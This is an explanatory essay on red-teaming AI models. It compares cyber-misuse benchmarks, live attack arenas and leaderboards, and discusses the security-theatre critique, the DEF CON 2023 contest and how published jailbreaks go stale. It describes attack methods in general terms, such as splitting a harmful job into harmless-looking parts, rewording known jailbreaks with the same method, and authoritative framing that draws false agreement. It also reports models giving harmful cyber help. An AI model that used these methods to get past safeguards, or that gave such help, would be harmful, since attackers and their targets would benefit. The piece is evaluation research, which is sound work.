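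*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that Scale AI tested six models in September 2026 on a fixed set of 1,849 human-written prompts about cyberattacks, using a language model to judge the replies. The worst performer, an openly available model, gave harmful help on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16 per cent, and the best two on less than 1 per cent.

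Each of the 1,849 prompts was a single message, but Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations, since attackers often split a job into parts that look harmless. They also recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. The prompts are a reasonable test of whether a model will answer a hostile question, but not of what a patient attacker could build with it.

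| Test | Source of the attacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Arena | Live people | Successful attacks per message sent |
| Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | Human attacks reused from the Arena | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| Scale AI's cyber prompts | Prompts that people wrote in advance | Share of prompts that draw harmful help |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Automated combinations of known methods, plus 500 chosen by one person | Number of universal jailbreaks, and the cost of finding one |

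A score of 1 per cent means something different in each row, so ranking models by taking one score from each test would be a mistake.

The testers also have commercial interests. Scale AI sells red teaming to frontier developers. Gray Swan sells them evaluations, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, and AI companies contribute to its prize money. It also sells products that scan and defend AI systems, which it promotes in *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* as drawing on the Arena's latest discoveries. A company that sells defences benefits when models look easy to break, while one that depends on developers for business has a reason not to embarrass them. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it isn't entirely separate from the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists FAR.AI and Gray Swan among the outside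 organisations that tested one developer's models before release.

This is a good reason to prefer tests whose methods outsiders can examine, though it doesn't show that anyone has distorted a result. FAR.AI has published far more about its calculations than most.

### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. It argued that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Governments were starting to rely on red teaming at the time. A US presidential order on AI mentioned it eight times without settling who should do it, what they should look for or what should happen afterwards.

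The six exercises did little to fill these gaps. Their goals were often vague, and crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, which could leave harder ones untested. Organisers published examples of the harmful output from only three exercises. It was often hard to tell whether developers had fixed what the attackers found, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The public would therefore learn almost nothing about a model's safety from a developer's announcement that it had red-teamed the model.

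This criticism is persuasive against treating red teaming as proof of safety, but weaker against using it to find faults, as Feffer and colleagues conceded. In every case they studied, the attackers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Developers have also become more willing to withhold a model over concerns about its safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2026, although better evidence about models' dangerous abilities probably contributed as much to this as any red-teaming score.

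### DEF CON 2023

One of the six exercises was the public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. It is a good test of the criticism because the organisers wanted to open up a process that companies had mostly kept private. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House article, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

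*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that the contest drew 2,244 people, who each had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task if they tried them all. According to ITPro Today, judges accepted 76 per cent of the submissions meant to show faulty maths, 61 per cent of those meant to show false geography and 45 per cent of those meant to show false legal information. Participants found it much harder to get the models to break their own rules.

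These percentages measure how often judges agreed that a contestant's submission had worked, not how often the models failed. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 17,469 conversations, but contestants made only 2,702 submissions, about one for every six or seven conversations. They presumably submitted the attempts they thought had worked, so the chance that any given attempt would produce faulty maths could have been much lower than 76 per cent.

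The public couldn't use the results to choose between models either. The published conversations don't identify the developer, according to the organisers' summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Even with the names attached, a ranking would have been unfair, because some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

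The criticism therefore largely applies to the contest as an assessment of how safe the models were, but the contest did better at finding faults. Many of the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. For example, a person who spoke with authority about a subject could get a model to agree with something false. The organisers concluded that innocent users might do the same by accident, which is useful for a developer to know even without a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

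At the following year's event, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants examined a single model with a shared set of testing tools, and the organisers concentrated on how people report flaws. This addresses some of the complaints about structure and follow-up, but it covers only one model.

Microsoft's red team defends partial tests on similar grounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on work on more than 100 products, that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking". They see its purpose as imitating real attacks on a complete product, which tests of the model alone can't fully cover. Such an exercise can be worthwhile without producing a meaningful percentage, provided that somebody fixes what it finds. FAR.AI's results support this, since every weakness it found involved a known class of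 attack that other developers were already defending against.

### How old attacks lose their value

The DEF CON organisers suggested that developers use the published conversations as a benchmark. Any such collection becomes less informative with age, because developers can train on the published attacks or write filters for them, and copies may end up in the internet text used for pre-training. The attacks then succeed less often, even if the model has only learned to recognise those particular messages.

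Timm and colleagues rarely copied a public jailbreak word for word in their attacks, because they expected developers to have already blocked the exact text. Instead, they wrote a new version using the same underlying method.

The same technique can show how outdated a test has become. Suppose a set of old attacks used to succeed 30 per cent of the time and now succeeds 2 per cent. A tester rewords each attack but keeps its method and intended harm, and the new versions succeed 18 per cent of the time. If the reworded attacks would also have succeeded 30 per cent of the time against the old model, only 12 of the 28 percentage points of improvement reflect protection that extends beyond the original wording.

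Keeping a test private slows this down, which is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items secret. But outsiders then can't check the items' quality, and testing a model through its developer's own service means sending the developer the prompts. Gray Swan also offers developers a stream of attack findings to use in safety training. A model trained on some Arena attacks might do better on a benchmark built from other Arena attacks without being equally well protected against people who have never visited the Arena.

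Using live attackers avoids the problem of outdated attacks. NIST favours competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their target. Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests with attacks that don't adapt can give a false sense of security. His company runs the competitions, but what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol supports his argument. Results are hard to compare across contests, however, because the attackers change and learn. A lower success rate than last year's could mean that the model is safer or that the attackers are less skilled.

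After developers have trained on a fixed set of attacks, they can still rerun it to check that the old attacks haven't started working again, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.
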